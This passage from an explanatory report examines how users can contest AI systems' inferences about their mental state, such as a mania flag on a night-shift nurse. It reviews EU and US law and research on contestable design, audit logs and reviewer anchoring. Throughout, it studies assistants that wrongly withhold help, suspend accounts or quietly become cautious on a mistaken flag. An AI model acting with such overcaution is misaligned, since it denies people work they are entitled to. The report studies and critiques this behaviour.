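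If the company refuses, she can go to court or complain for free to the Irish Data Protection Commission. The Commission must update her within three months, but she could already be running the bakery by then.

If OpenAI had alerted the cousin and then accepted that the flag was wrong, the duty to pass on corrections under Article 19 would probably require it to tell the cousin. OpenAI doesn't otherwise offer to do this.

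Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits companies from making significant decisions about people by software alone unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

Losing an account that a user depends on is probably significant enough, but the right does not cover most of the responses companies use. Switching a user to another model is automatic but probably too minor, and a police referral, though serious, comes after human review. *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) notes that it is uncertain whether the right extends to decisions that software influences but does not make alone.

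The EU's Court of Justice extended the right somewhat in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored her ability to repay. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew "strongly" on it, since otherwise neither company would have to explain the score. The nurse could make a similar argument if a reviewer had approved her suspension after a glance at the flag. However, the ruling concerned two separate companies, and a court might not extend it to decisions made within one.

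Article 22 gives health data stronger protection still. It forbids automated decisions based on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits them for reasons of substantial public interest. A clause in the terms of service is unlikely to count as explicit consent, so the company in the example would probably be breaking the law even if its detector was accurate. Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but kept tight limits on automated decisions that use health data.

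In February 2025 the Court of Justice decided how much a company has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. The court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how a company actually used their data to reach a result. Sending them a formula isn't enough. Telling them how different data would have changed the outcome may be acceptable. If the company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to the regulator or court, which decides what the person can see.

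Such an explanation would help the nurse. The company could delete the sentence about two sleepless nights from her message and run the detector again. If the flag disappeared, she would know to explain her shifts and not the bakery.

### The right to reasonable inferences

Suppose the nurse asks the company to correct the flag. The company might reply that the record is accurate, because it lists "possible mania" and the software did classify mania as possible. The law gives this reply some support, since people can easily correct a wrong birth date but it is much less clear that they can correct somebody's assessment of them.

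Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study technology law and ethics at Oxford, described this gap in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), citing two rulings by the Court of Justice. In 2014 the court held that immigration applicants could see the personal facts in their files but had no right to the officials' legal analysis of them. In 2017 it held that an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments were personal data, but that the candidate couldn't use the right of correction to fix wrong answers. Wachter and Mittelstadt concluded that data protection law controls the data used in an assessment much better than the conclusions drawn from it.

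They proposed a new right for "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade someone's privacy or could damage her reputation, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. An inference of mania fits this description almost perfectly. Before using it, a company would have to justify three things:

1. Why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference. The company would have to defend judging the nurse's sanity from what she typed while asking for help with a letter.
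2. Why the inference is relevant to the decision. Even if she were manic, it isn't obvious that the company should suspend her account.
3. Whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. In the earlier example of a million users, the company would have to admit that only 12% of the people it flagged were impaired.

The nurse could then challenge an inference she thought unreasonable. The company would have to justify it, and she could dispute the method without having to prove that she was sane, which would largely avoid the circularity problem.

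The proposal is limited because an inference can be reasonable and still wrong about a particular person. If 95% of the people a detector flagged were manic, the company would have a good defence of its method, but the nurse might be among the other 5% and still need someone to look at her rota. The right would also be hard to use against a chatbot that became more cautious without recording why.

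Later rulings have partly closed the gap. The Austrian customer won a right to an explanation, which makes an unreasonable inference easier to identify, but the EU has not adopted a general duty to justify inferences in advance.

### Changes under negotiation

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would no longer frame Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, also preferred the existing structure. The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), restored the prohibition.

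The note kept one change that favours companies, which would let them treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. A company might then argue more easily that it needs automatic suspensions to provide its service, but the nurse could still demand a human review and contest the result.

The Commission also wanted to let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might have claimed that the nurse had such a purpose, because she wants her flag to fight a suspension. The Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would instead require the company to prove that the person intended to abuse the right, for example by showing that they had offered to withdraw the request in return for a benefit.

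None of this is law yet. The governments agreed their position on 21 October, but final negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has settled its own (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that this should happen in February. The nurse can therefore rely on the existing Article 22 in December 2026.

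### European platform law

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, provides a process much more like an ordinary appeal. Under Article 17, a service that stores users' information must give a user its reasons for suspending their account or removing their content by the time the restriction starts. It must state the facts it relied on, whether it used software to decide, and how the user can challenge the decision.

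Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to accept free complaints for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so software can't reject a complaint by itself. A user who loses can take the dispute to a certified outside body under Article 21, usually free or for a small fee. The body should decide within 90 days, or 180 if the case is very complex, but it can't force the platform to comply.

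The nurse may not have any of these rights. Articles 20 and 21 apply to services that spread users' information to the public, which a private chat doesn't do. A custom chatbot that a user publishes for others is a better fit. Article 17 is broader and might cover a chat service, because the service stores past conversations.

But Articles 17 and 20 also concern restrictions that a company imposes because a user's content is illegal or breaks its terms, and being manic is neither illegal nor a breach of terms. A European who made the San Francisco man's joke about shooting Anthropic's chief executive would be in a better position, since threats do break the company's rules. The nurse, who did nothing wrong, could therefore have less protection than that user.

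On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", which subjects it to the DSA's strictest rules. PPC Land (2026) reports that OpenAI declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million, and has until the end of December to comply. Lawyers had disagreed about whether a service that writes its own answers counts as a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued in February that it should, because the legal classification should depend on what the service does for people.

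ChatGPT's designation as a search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act won't do much for an individual user. OpenAI will have to assess the serious risks that ChatGPT creates, including risks to mental well-being and fundamental rights, take steps to reduce them and pay for independent audits. Those duties cover both wrongly trusting and wrongly doubting users, so an auditor could reasonably ask how often OpenAI's crisis flags are mistaken. But the rights to complain and to go to an outside body belong to users of online platforms, and the designation doesn't make ChatGPT an online platform. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many open questions to remain until the Commission begins supervising the company.

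Anthropic calculated that Claude's monthly EU user count was well below the 45 million threshold in the six months to October 2025. It directs EU users who need help to the chat tool on its support page.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025. Its overview says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the DSA, but doesn't list them. It describes blocking illegal web addresses through an outside search provider, which suggests web search is one. It also describes training Claude to recognise when a user might be distressed, but presents this as a general protection that extends to features outside the DSA. A user who thought Claude had misread her distress couldn't tell from the overview whether she was entitled to complain under the Act.

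### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules on "emotion recognition" don't cover inferences from the content of a user's messages. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about physical or behavioural characteristics, such as the face or voice. The Commission's 2025 guidelines confirm that inferring emotions from written text falls outside this definition, but that inferring them from the way someone types falls within it.

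The rules would cover a voice assistant that inferred despair from the nurse's trembling voice, but not one that turned her speech into text and inferred despair from the words. The Act bans emotion recognition in schools except for medical or safety reasons, yet the ban wouldn't cover software like Gaggle that reads what pupils write. The Act also distinguishes emotions from physical states such as pain and fatigue, so inferring tiredness from a face would not legally count as emotion recognition.

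Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a significant decision about them using a high-risk AI system. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emotion recognition, hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency calls, but a chatbot's text classifier probably isn't on it. Article 86 sets no deadline for the explanation and doesn't require the organisation to reconsider the decision.

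The EU has also delayed the rules for these high-risk uses until December 2027, so Article 86 will probably be of little use before then. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the changes on 29 June. The changes also set new dates for the duty to tell people when a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them, according to Digital Policy Alert.

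### State laws in the United States

If the nurse lived in the United States, her rights would depend on her state. New York and California require companies that offer companion chatbots (those designed or able to sustain a relationship with a user) to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. California also requires companies to publish their protocols and, from July 2027, to report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

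Neither law gives a user a way to dispute the inference. The Californian reports don't have to include the number of mistaken referrals. In California, people can sue a company that harms them by breaking the law, but a needless referral doesn't break it. This gives companies a reason to refer too many people rather than too few. The laws also add no right of appeal if a company chooses to do something more drastic than give a helpline number.

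California's general privacy law offers more. It counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone, including her psychological trends. A Californian can ask to see such an inference and have it corrected, and the company has 45 days to respond, or 90 if it needs longer. If it refuses to correct information about her health, she can add a statement of up to 250 words to her record. The nurse could use this statement to explain her night shifts and her sick child, though the company wouldn't have to believe her.

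Colorado has come closest to a general right of appeal, though it has since narrowed its law. In 2024 it passed an AI law that included a right to appeal some automated decisions. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to start, so the original will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement starts on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

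Under the new law, a company that uses automated technology in a "consequential decision" has 30 days after an adverse result to explain the decision in plain language and tell the person how to contest it, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The person can have inaccurate data corrected and ask for "meaningful human review". But ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the company must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". EPIC, a privacy group, adds that many industries are exempt and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so the nurse couldn't sue.

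The law's definition of automated technology is broad enough to include a classifier for mania. But consequential decisions concern matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and healthcare, and a chatbot account isn't one of them. The nurse would have a much better case if she regretted the bakery, applied for her old job and was turned down because the hospital's hiring software had scored her as unstable.

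California has similar rules for automated decisions, which companies must follow from January 2027. DLA Piper (2026) explains that Californians can opt out of such decisions unless the company lets them appeal to a human reviewer instead. These rules also don't cover chatbot accounts. An American user therefore has better rights if an employer relies on an inference about her mind than if the company that made the inference acts on it.

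### Which kind of procedure suits an instant judgement

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban considered whether people should have a right to challenge AI decisions in general, including those made by private companies, and saw merit in the idea. American proposals had concentrated on audits and impact assessments, which examine a whole system. An audit might show that a detector is usually wrong about the people it flags, but not whether the detector is wrong about the nurse.

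Kaminski and Urban compared four existing procedures. These differ in how precisely the law sets out the steps, and in whether it also gives people a substantive right to rely on:

| Procedure | How a person contests the decision | What a similar rule would do for the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | She can demand human intervention, but the law leaves the steps and the test open | Give her a review on terms that the company largely chooses |
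| US copyright takedowns | A website removes material after a complaint, and restores it 10 to 14 working days after the user's counter-notice unless the copyright owner sues | Restore her account unless the company took a further formal step |
| US credit card disputes | The customer writes within 60 days, and the card company must investigate within two billing cycles and can't collect the disputed sum meanwhile | Stop the company from acting on the flag until it had investigated |
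| EU right to be forgotten | She asks a search engine to remove results about her, and can take a refusal to the regulator | Make the company weigh her privacy against its reasons for keeping the flag |

The credit card dispute procedure seems the best model for challenging a stored flag or a suspended account. The card company has to investigate by a deadline, and the customer doesn't have to pay the disputed amount while she waits. The card company can afford this because the sum is usually small. An AI company that wrongly trusted a user might contribute to a death, so it should be allowed to keep showing her a helpline number during the investigation, but not to share the flag with anyone else.

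Two billing cycles would be too long to wait for the resignation letter, since an assistant that judges the nurse in seconds can also reconsider in seconds. Under the copyright procedure, a user who sends a counter-notice doesn't have to win an argument before the website restores her material. Similarly, the assistant could write the letter once the nurse had explained her shifts, without first deciding whether it believed her.

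The copyright procedure also discourages objections, a weakness that an AI company should avoid. In a 2016 study, Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield found that people rarely send counter-notices, partly because sending one exposes them to a lawsuit. If objecting to a flag could lead to a closer inspection of her old chats, the nurse might well keep quiet.

None of the four procedures would help much with a police visit, because each begins after the decision.

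## Research on designing AI decisions that people can contest

Designers and computer scientists have tried to build AI systems whose decisions people can challenge. They have mostly studied decisions about loans, public services and social media posts, so their proposals don't always suit a judgement about someone's state of mind.

### Five features and six practices

In 2022 the design researcher Kars Alfrink and colleagues reviewed academic proposals for contestable AI and combined them into a framework. It lists five features that a system should have and six practices for the organisation that builds and runs it. The features connect the system's developers, the staff who can correct or override it, the people it makes decisions about, and third parties such as regulators and campaign groups.

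Suppose a company's software has flagged the nurse for suspected mania. Each feature would help her in some ways and not in others:

| Feature | How it could help the nurse | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Another organisation's detector checks the flag, and a person settles any disagreement | Both detectors may mistake night shifts for mania |
| Interactive control | She adds the fact that she works nights | Someone who is manic could add it too |
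| Explanations | She learns that the two sleepless nights led to the flag | The stated reason may not be the real one |
| Human review on request | Someone with the power to remove the flag reads her rota | The review may come too late for tonight's letter |
| Tools for outside scrutiny | Researchers compare error rates for night workers and other users | She gets no help with her own flag |

Interactive control can mean overriding a decision or only adding context to it. Letting the nurse override the flag makes sense if the assistant has only suggested rest before writing her letter. If the company is considering an alert to her cousin, it should consider the context she adds but may not want to give her a veto.

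Alfrink and colleagues also want companies to justify their decisions as well as explain them. "You mentioned two nights without sleep" explains the flag, but to justify withholding the letter, the company would have to argue that the delay probably does more good than harm.

In some of the reviewed work, researchers argue that software can't handle a challenge by itself because it can describe how it reached a decision but not why the decision is right. This argument is less convincing now that an assistant can discuss at length whether it should have withheld a letter. A better reason for involving a person is that the assistant may have made the mistake itself and may be unable to remove the flag.

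The six practices are to set limits before launch, involve affected people in debates about the design, test the system during development, monitor it afterwards, teach users about its weaknesses, and submit to outside oversight. The design debates could be especially useful for mania, because people who have had manic episodes may want an early warning, while people who work odd hours may not want the software to intervene. A company that consulted only one of these groups would probably set the wrong warning threshold for the other.

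Many of the papers the framework is based on proposed ideas without testing them, and Alfrink and colleagues left testing their framework to later work.

### Whether an appeal makes a decision seem fairer

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment that tested several forms of appeal in social media moderation. The experiment measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy people found the automated decisions, and how much control they felt they had. None of the appeal designs did better on these measures than offering no appeal. In their appeals, people objected to the decision itself, but also to the purpose of moderation, the use of automation and the system's inconsistency.

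An experiment on loans had a more encouraging result. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025), 267 people read about Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application a bank had rejected. The story had 24 versions, which varied in whether Kim received an explanation, whether an employee checked the software's less confident decisions, how Kim could appeal, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

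The possibility of an appeal made the procedure seem fairer, and an explanation made people rate the information Kim received as fairer. Human oversight of the original decision had no detectable effect on how fair the procedure seemed.

The appeals did much more to convince people that the bank could correct a mistake than that Kim had a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for Kim's chance to express a view was −1.84 without an appeal. It rose to −0.81 when Kim could send more information, and to −0.65 when a new human reviewer would decide.

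The two experiments' results may differ because people in the first wrote appeals, while those in the second only read that Kim could appeal. An appeal form may seem fairer to people who haven't had to use it. The loan experiment also asked about separate aspects of fairness, which could have revealed effects that a broader question would miss.

A later study in Yurrita Semperena's dissertation did find that human involvement made decisions seem fairer. It also suggests that people can contribute at stages other than the final decision. In the nurse's case, someone who had worked nights might do more good by helping to design the detector than by approving its flags.

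People's opinion of a procedure also depends heavily on whether they agree with the result. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed Facebook users decisions attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a jury of six users or a panel of six experts. Participants saw the expert panel as more legitimate than the algorithm or the jury, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. Agreement with the outcome also had the most consistent effect on perceived legitimacy in *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation as more legitimate?*, an experiment with 607 TikTok users in Indonesia and Pakistan.

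User satisfaction is a poor measure of how well an appeals process works for judgements about someone's state of mind, because a manic user who persuaded the company to remove a correct flag would probably be satisfied. The company needs to know how many wrong flags and how many correct flags its appeals remove. Perceived fairness still matters because people who expect unfair treatment may not appeal.

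In another 2022 study, Henrietta Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. A company may struggle to provide all three at five in the morning, but it could let the assistant write the letter straight away and have a person review the stored flag the next day.

### What people need before they can object

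Many people never appeal when a social media platform removes their content. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey by Sarah Myers West of people whose content had been removed. Of these people, 245 hadn't appealed, and some of them didn't know how or expected no reply. The 230 who had appealed also had difficulties, and some said the platform had told them they could appeal but hadn't given them any instructions.

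In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) studied responses to a proposed Australian framework for AI ethics. They identified barriers including a lack of notice, poor explanations and missing information about how to appeal. The nurse would face a lack of notice if an assistant became more cautious without telling her.

*Contestability on the Margins*, a study of marginalised people applying for public services in the United States and India, found that applicants needed to know why they had been turned down, but that fear or a lack of legal knowledge could still stop them from contesting the decision. The nurse might reasonably fear that a dispute about mania could reach her licensing body.

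*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) takes as its example software that Amsterdam had planned to use to find illegal holiday rentals. The researchers interviewed 21 people who had rented out their own homes. The interviewees wanted help understanding a decision, support from both the city and others in the same position, and clarity about who was responsible.

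A few of those interviewed said they wouldn't have read the information sheet about the software if the interview hadn't required it. Some only discovered their objections while reading it. A link to a long policy therefore probably wouldn't help the nurse much. The assistant could instead tell her in the chat which sentence triggered the flag and how to dispute it.

For *Contestability For Content Moderation* (2021), Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues held nine design workshops with 33 people from groups that moderation had harmed, including artists and members of racial and sexual minorities. In their designs, the participants asked for better representation, clearer communication and more compassion. Compassion seems particularly important when a company tells someone it still thinks she may be ill.

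The same paper describes how Facebook suspended Lance Brown Eyes because its software treated his Native American surname as false. Many users with similar names appealed individually, but Facebook didn't change the software until people went to the press. An AI company could repeat this mistake by clearing night workers one at a time without correcting the detector that wrongly flagged them. It should group successful appeals by cause and investigate any cause that recurs.

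There is little research on contesting mental-health inferences, although one of the earliest papers on contestable AI was about mental health. In 2017 Tad Hirsch and colleagues described a tool that automatically assessed psychotherapists, and argued that the people it evaluated should be able to challenge its assessments. But the tool assessed the therapists' work rather than their state of mind, so a therapist who disputed a low score didn't have to overcome a suspicion that she couldn't reason.

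An AI company could study the harder case by telling a random half of flagged users which sentence led to the flag. Clinicians would separately interview a sample from each half. The company could then see whether the extra information helped users who were well correct mistakes, and whether it helped users in danger get a correct flag removed.

### Contestation as a formal dialogue

Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, propose treating a challenge as a formal dialogue between the affected person and a representative of the system. They take turns to offer arguments, each of which has a premise and a conclusion. The proposal uses three types of argument:

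- A supposition states a conclusion without evidence, such as "Your loan should be rejected." The other side can dispute it by supposing the opposite, which has the same effect as asking why.
- An association gives a reason, such as "You cannot apply for a youth loan, because you are over 18." The other side can dispute the reason or offer a stronger argument for a different conclusion.
- A perception relies on the information the system received, such as the age on an identity card. The other side can still dispute it if that information is wrong or the system has misread it.

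Perceptions are generally the strongest arguments and suppositions the weakest. The strength of everything in between depends on the context.

Suppose a user writes, "I've counted out the tablets, and by Sunday nobody will have to worry about me." The company restricts her account because it infers that she intends to kill herself, and she appeals. The dialogue could go as follows:

1. The company supposes that she is suicidal, and she supposes that she isn't.
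2. The company offers an association: a person who counts out tablets and expects to be gone by Sunday is probably suicidal, and she wrote that she had done this.
3. She replies, "This is a scene from my novel." She accepts the company's general rule but disputes its premise that she was writing about herself.
4. The company offers a perception, which is that the message uses the word "I".
5. She offers another perception. Earlier in the conversation she pasted a chapter with a first-person narrator who is stealing tablets from a pharmacy.
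6. If the company has no stronger argument, her appeal succeeds.

The novel removes the company's reason for thinking that she is in danger, which is enough if the company has the burden of proof. It doesn't prove that she is safe, since novelists can be suicidal too.

The company might answer that people sometimes use fiction to disguise a real plan. The formal dialogue can include this argument but can't determine its strength, which depends on how often people do this. Suppose 30% of users who send such a message are suicidal. If 5% of the suicidal users and 50% of the others had shared an earlier chapter, the chapter would lower the probability that the user is suicidal to about 4%. If 25% of the suicidal users had shared one instead of 5%, the probability would still be about 18%.

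Dignum and colleagues note that an institution would need a strict list of permitted arguments and evidence before software could help settle such disputes. People could also challenge the list. When someone's state of mind is in dispute, the list should exclude the circular argument that her denial is unreliable because she is impaired. The company could still doubt her for other reasons, such as an earlier message in which she described the same plan as her own.

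The dialogue ends when one side can't produce a strong enough argument, and that side loses. This would be unfair to a nurse who stopped replying because she had fallen asleep. A company that adopted the method should let her pause and resume the appeal, and shouldn't count her silence as a loss.

### Scoring a system's contestability

A company might want a single number for how contestable its system is. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, offer the Contestability Assessment Score, which runs from 0 to 1. An assessor scores eight properties, divides each score by its maximum and adds the results together using these weights:

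| Property | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 |
| Traceability | 0.12 |
| Safeguards against retaliation or harm | 0.12 |
| Adaptation after challenges | 0.10 |
| Auditing | 0.10 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 |
| Quality of explanations, as users rate it | 0.07 |

In one of the paper's examples, hospital software examines chest X-rays for disease, and clinicians can challenge its conclusions. The system scores 0.551 even though patients have no formal appeal and the hospital doesn't tell them they have a right to contest.

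Because the score is a weighted sum, a strong result on one property can make up for a complete failure on another. A company could score 0.59, higher than the hospital, by explaining its flags perfectly, keeping complete logs and hiring outside auditors, even if it accepted no challenges to its decisions.

The eight properties make a useful checklist, but a company should set a minimum for some of them, such as openness to contestation, before it adds up the scores. Moreira and colleagues also give a more abstract formula that includes the success rate of the group that succeeds least often. This would draw attention to patients whose low success rate doesn't show in an average. But a low success rate can also mean the original decisions were good.

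### What an audit log should contain

A reviewer can't assess a flag properly without knowing what the system did at the time. An audit log for the nurse's flag might look like this:

| What the company records | Invented entry | What the nurse could see |
|---|---|---|
| Messages relied on | Her message at 5:02 a.m., with the surrounding conversation | All of it |
| Model and prompt version | Mania detector 3.1, with the November instructions | The version and a plain description |
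| Score and threshold | 12% probability, with review above 10% | Both, perhaps rounded |
| Reviewer's reasons | "Little sleep and a sudden decision, but a coherent plan" | The reasons, without the reviewer's name |
| Recipients | One member of the review team | Everyone outside the company, and the roles of staff |
| Outcome of any appeal | Flag removed after she sent her rota | The outcome and the reasons |

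The conversation has to include the assistant's replies. Their absence is part of the dispute in the Brazilian farmer's case. The version matters because the company may have changed its model or instructions since then. Without knowing the version, nobody could tell whether the mistake would happen again.

A score of 12% should mean that about 12 in every 100 users with that score are impaired. A classifier's raw scores often don't match the actual rates, so the company would need to check them against cases where it knows whether the user was impaired.

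Some adverse inferences don't produce a score. If a chat model becomes cautious because of its general instructions, the company could have it write a short note explaining why whenever it withholds help. The explanation can be wrong, so a reviewer could test it by running the conversation several times with and without the sentence about sleep and comparing the replies. This test is possible only while the company still has that version of the model.

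The nurse should normally be able to see everything in the log that concerns her, and the law may entitle her to much of it. There are reasons for a few exceptions, since revealing exact thresholds could help someone hide a crisis, and immediate notice of a police referral could endanger a third person. If notice of a referral would be dangerous, the company should delay it and set a date for reconsidering the delay. A log that only technicians can open, as in the X-ray example, is of little use to the person who wants to appeal.

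The log also creates a new danger because it can become a mental-health record. Clinicians must keep their notes confidential and usually examine the patient, but the detector might record "possible mania" in the nurse's log because of one message she wrote after a shift. Staff could misuse the log, thieves could steal it, and a court could order the company to hand it over. If the detector made the same mistake every month for a year, the log could make her appear to have a long illness.

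The log would do less harm if it described what the user wrote, as in "the message mentions two nights without sleep", rather than using words that sound like a diagnosis, such as "the user is manic". The company should also keep the log out of the assistant's memory and away from its detectors, or an old mistake could become evidence for a new one. It should record everyone who opens the log.

How long the company should keep the log depends on what it did. If the assistant only suggested rest, the company needs no record beyond the conversation itself. For a hidden restriction or a suspension, it could keep the log until the appeal deadline has passed. For a police referral, it should keep the log for as long as the police or a court might need it.

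When the company removes a wrong flag, the nurse may want the whole log deleted, or she may need proof of the correction to show someone who heard about the flag. The company could let her choose. In either case, it could count the error anonymously, so that deleting the log doesn't hide how often the detector is wrong.

### How human review can fail

A reviewer who sees "possible mania" before reading the conversation may look for signs that confirm it. Psychologists call this kind of influence anchoring. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% with correct suggestions to 46% with wrong ones, so experience only partly protected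 them.

The radiologists' numbers may not apply to conversations, which are in some ways harder to interpret than mammograms. The problem is still easy to reduce. A reviewer could read the conversation and write down a judgement before seeing the flag or the score. The company could also mix in conversations from volunteers whose state of mind clinicians had already assessed. Reviewers would then know that some of the people were well, and the company could measure how often each reviewer was wrong.

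The detector in the earlier example flagged 11,335 of one million users. Reviewing each flag for ten minutes would take about 1,900 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. If the company ran the detector every week, it would need more than 50 full-time reviewers per million users. The company would be tempted to shorten each review, and a reviewer with 30 seconds can do little except agree with the software. Human review therefore makes most sense for serious responses and for appeals.

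*AppealMod* (2023) tested a way to reduce the work of Reddit's volunteer moderators, who handle appeals from people they have banned. In a four-month randomised experiment, a system asked these people for more information before a moderator looked at their case. Moderators had to read only 30% of the initial appeals but granted about as many as before.

This suggests that most of the people who gave up would have lost anyway, although different people may have succeeded. Extra questions could do more harm in an appeal about mental health, where a well person might give up from exhaustion and someone in distress might find the form impossible. The company should ask only for information that could change the result, save unfinished answers and let a friend help. Automating the appeals would save even more work, but Are's *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram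 and TikTok content moderation* describes the barriers that automated appeals created for users such as activists and sex educators.

People who review an AI's flag that a user may be manic need some clinical training. They should know, for example, that people with mania can sleep little without feeling tired, unlike people kept awake by work. But even trained reviewers can't examine someone through a chat log, and clinicians often disagree about the same messages. Clinicians who mostly see ill people may also expect to find illness. Including a reviewer who has experienced mania, or one who has worked night shifts, could help.

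A second reviewer is useful only if she doesn't simply repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose each reviewer is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 4% of cases. If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's decision half the time, both will be wrong in 12%. Hiding the first decision from the second reviewer would help, but the two could still make the same error because they read the same misleading message.

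In the loan experiment, one appeal let Kim send new information to the original decision-maker. In the other, a new human reviewer decided again using only the information Kim had already provided. People rated the two appeals about equally fair overall, but saw the new reviewer as more ethical. A combination of the two would serve the nurse best. Someone who hadn't seen the first decision would read her rota, ask her about anything still unclear and have the authority to remove the flag.
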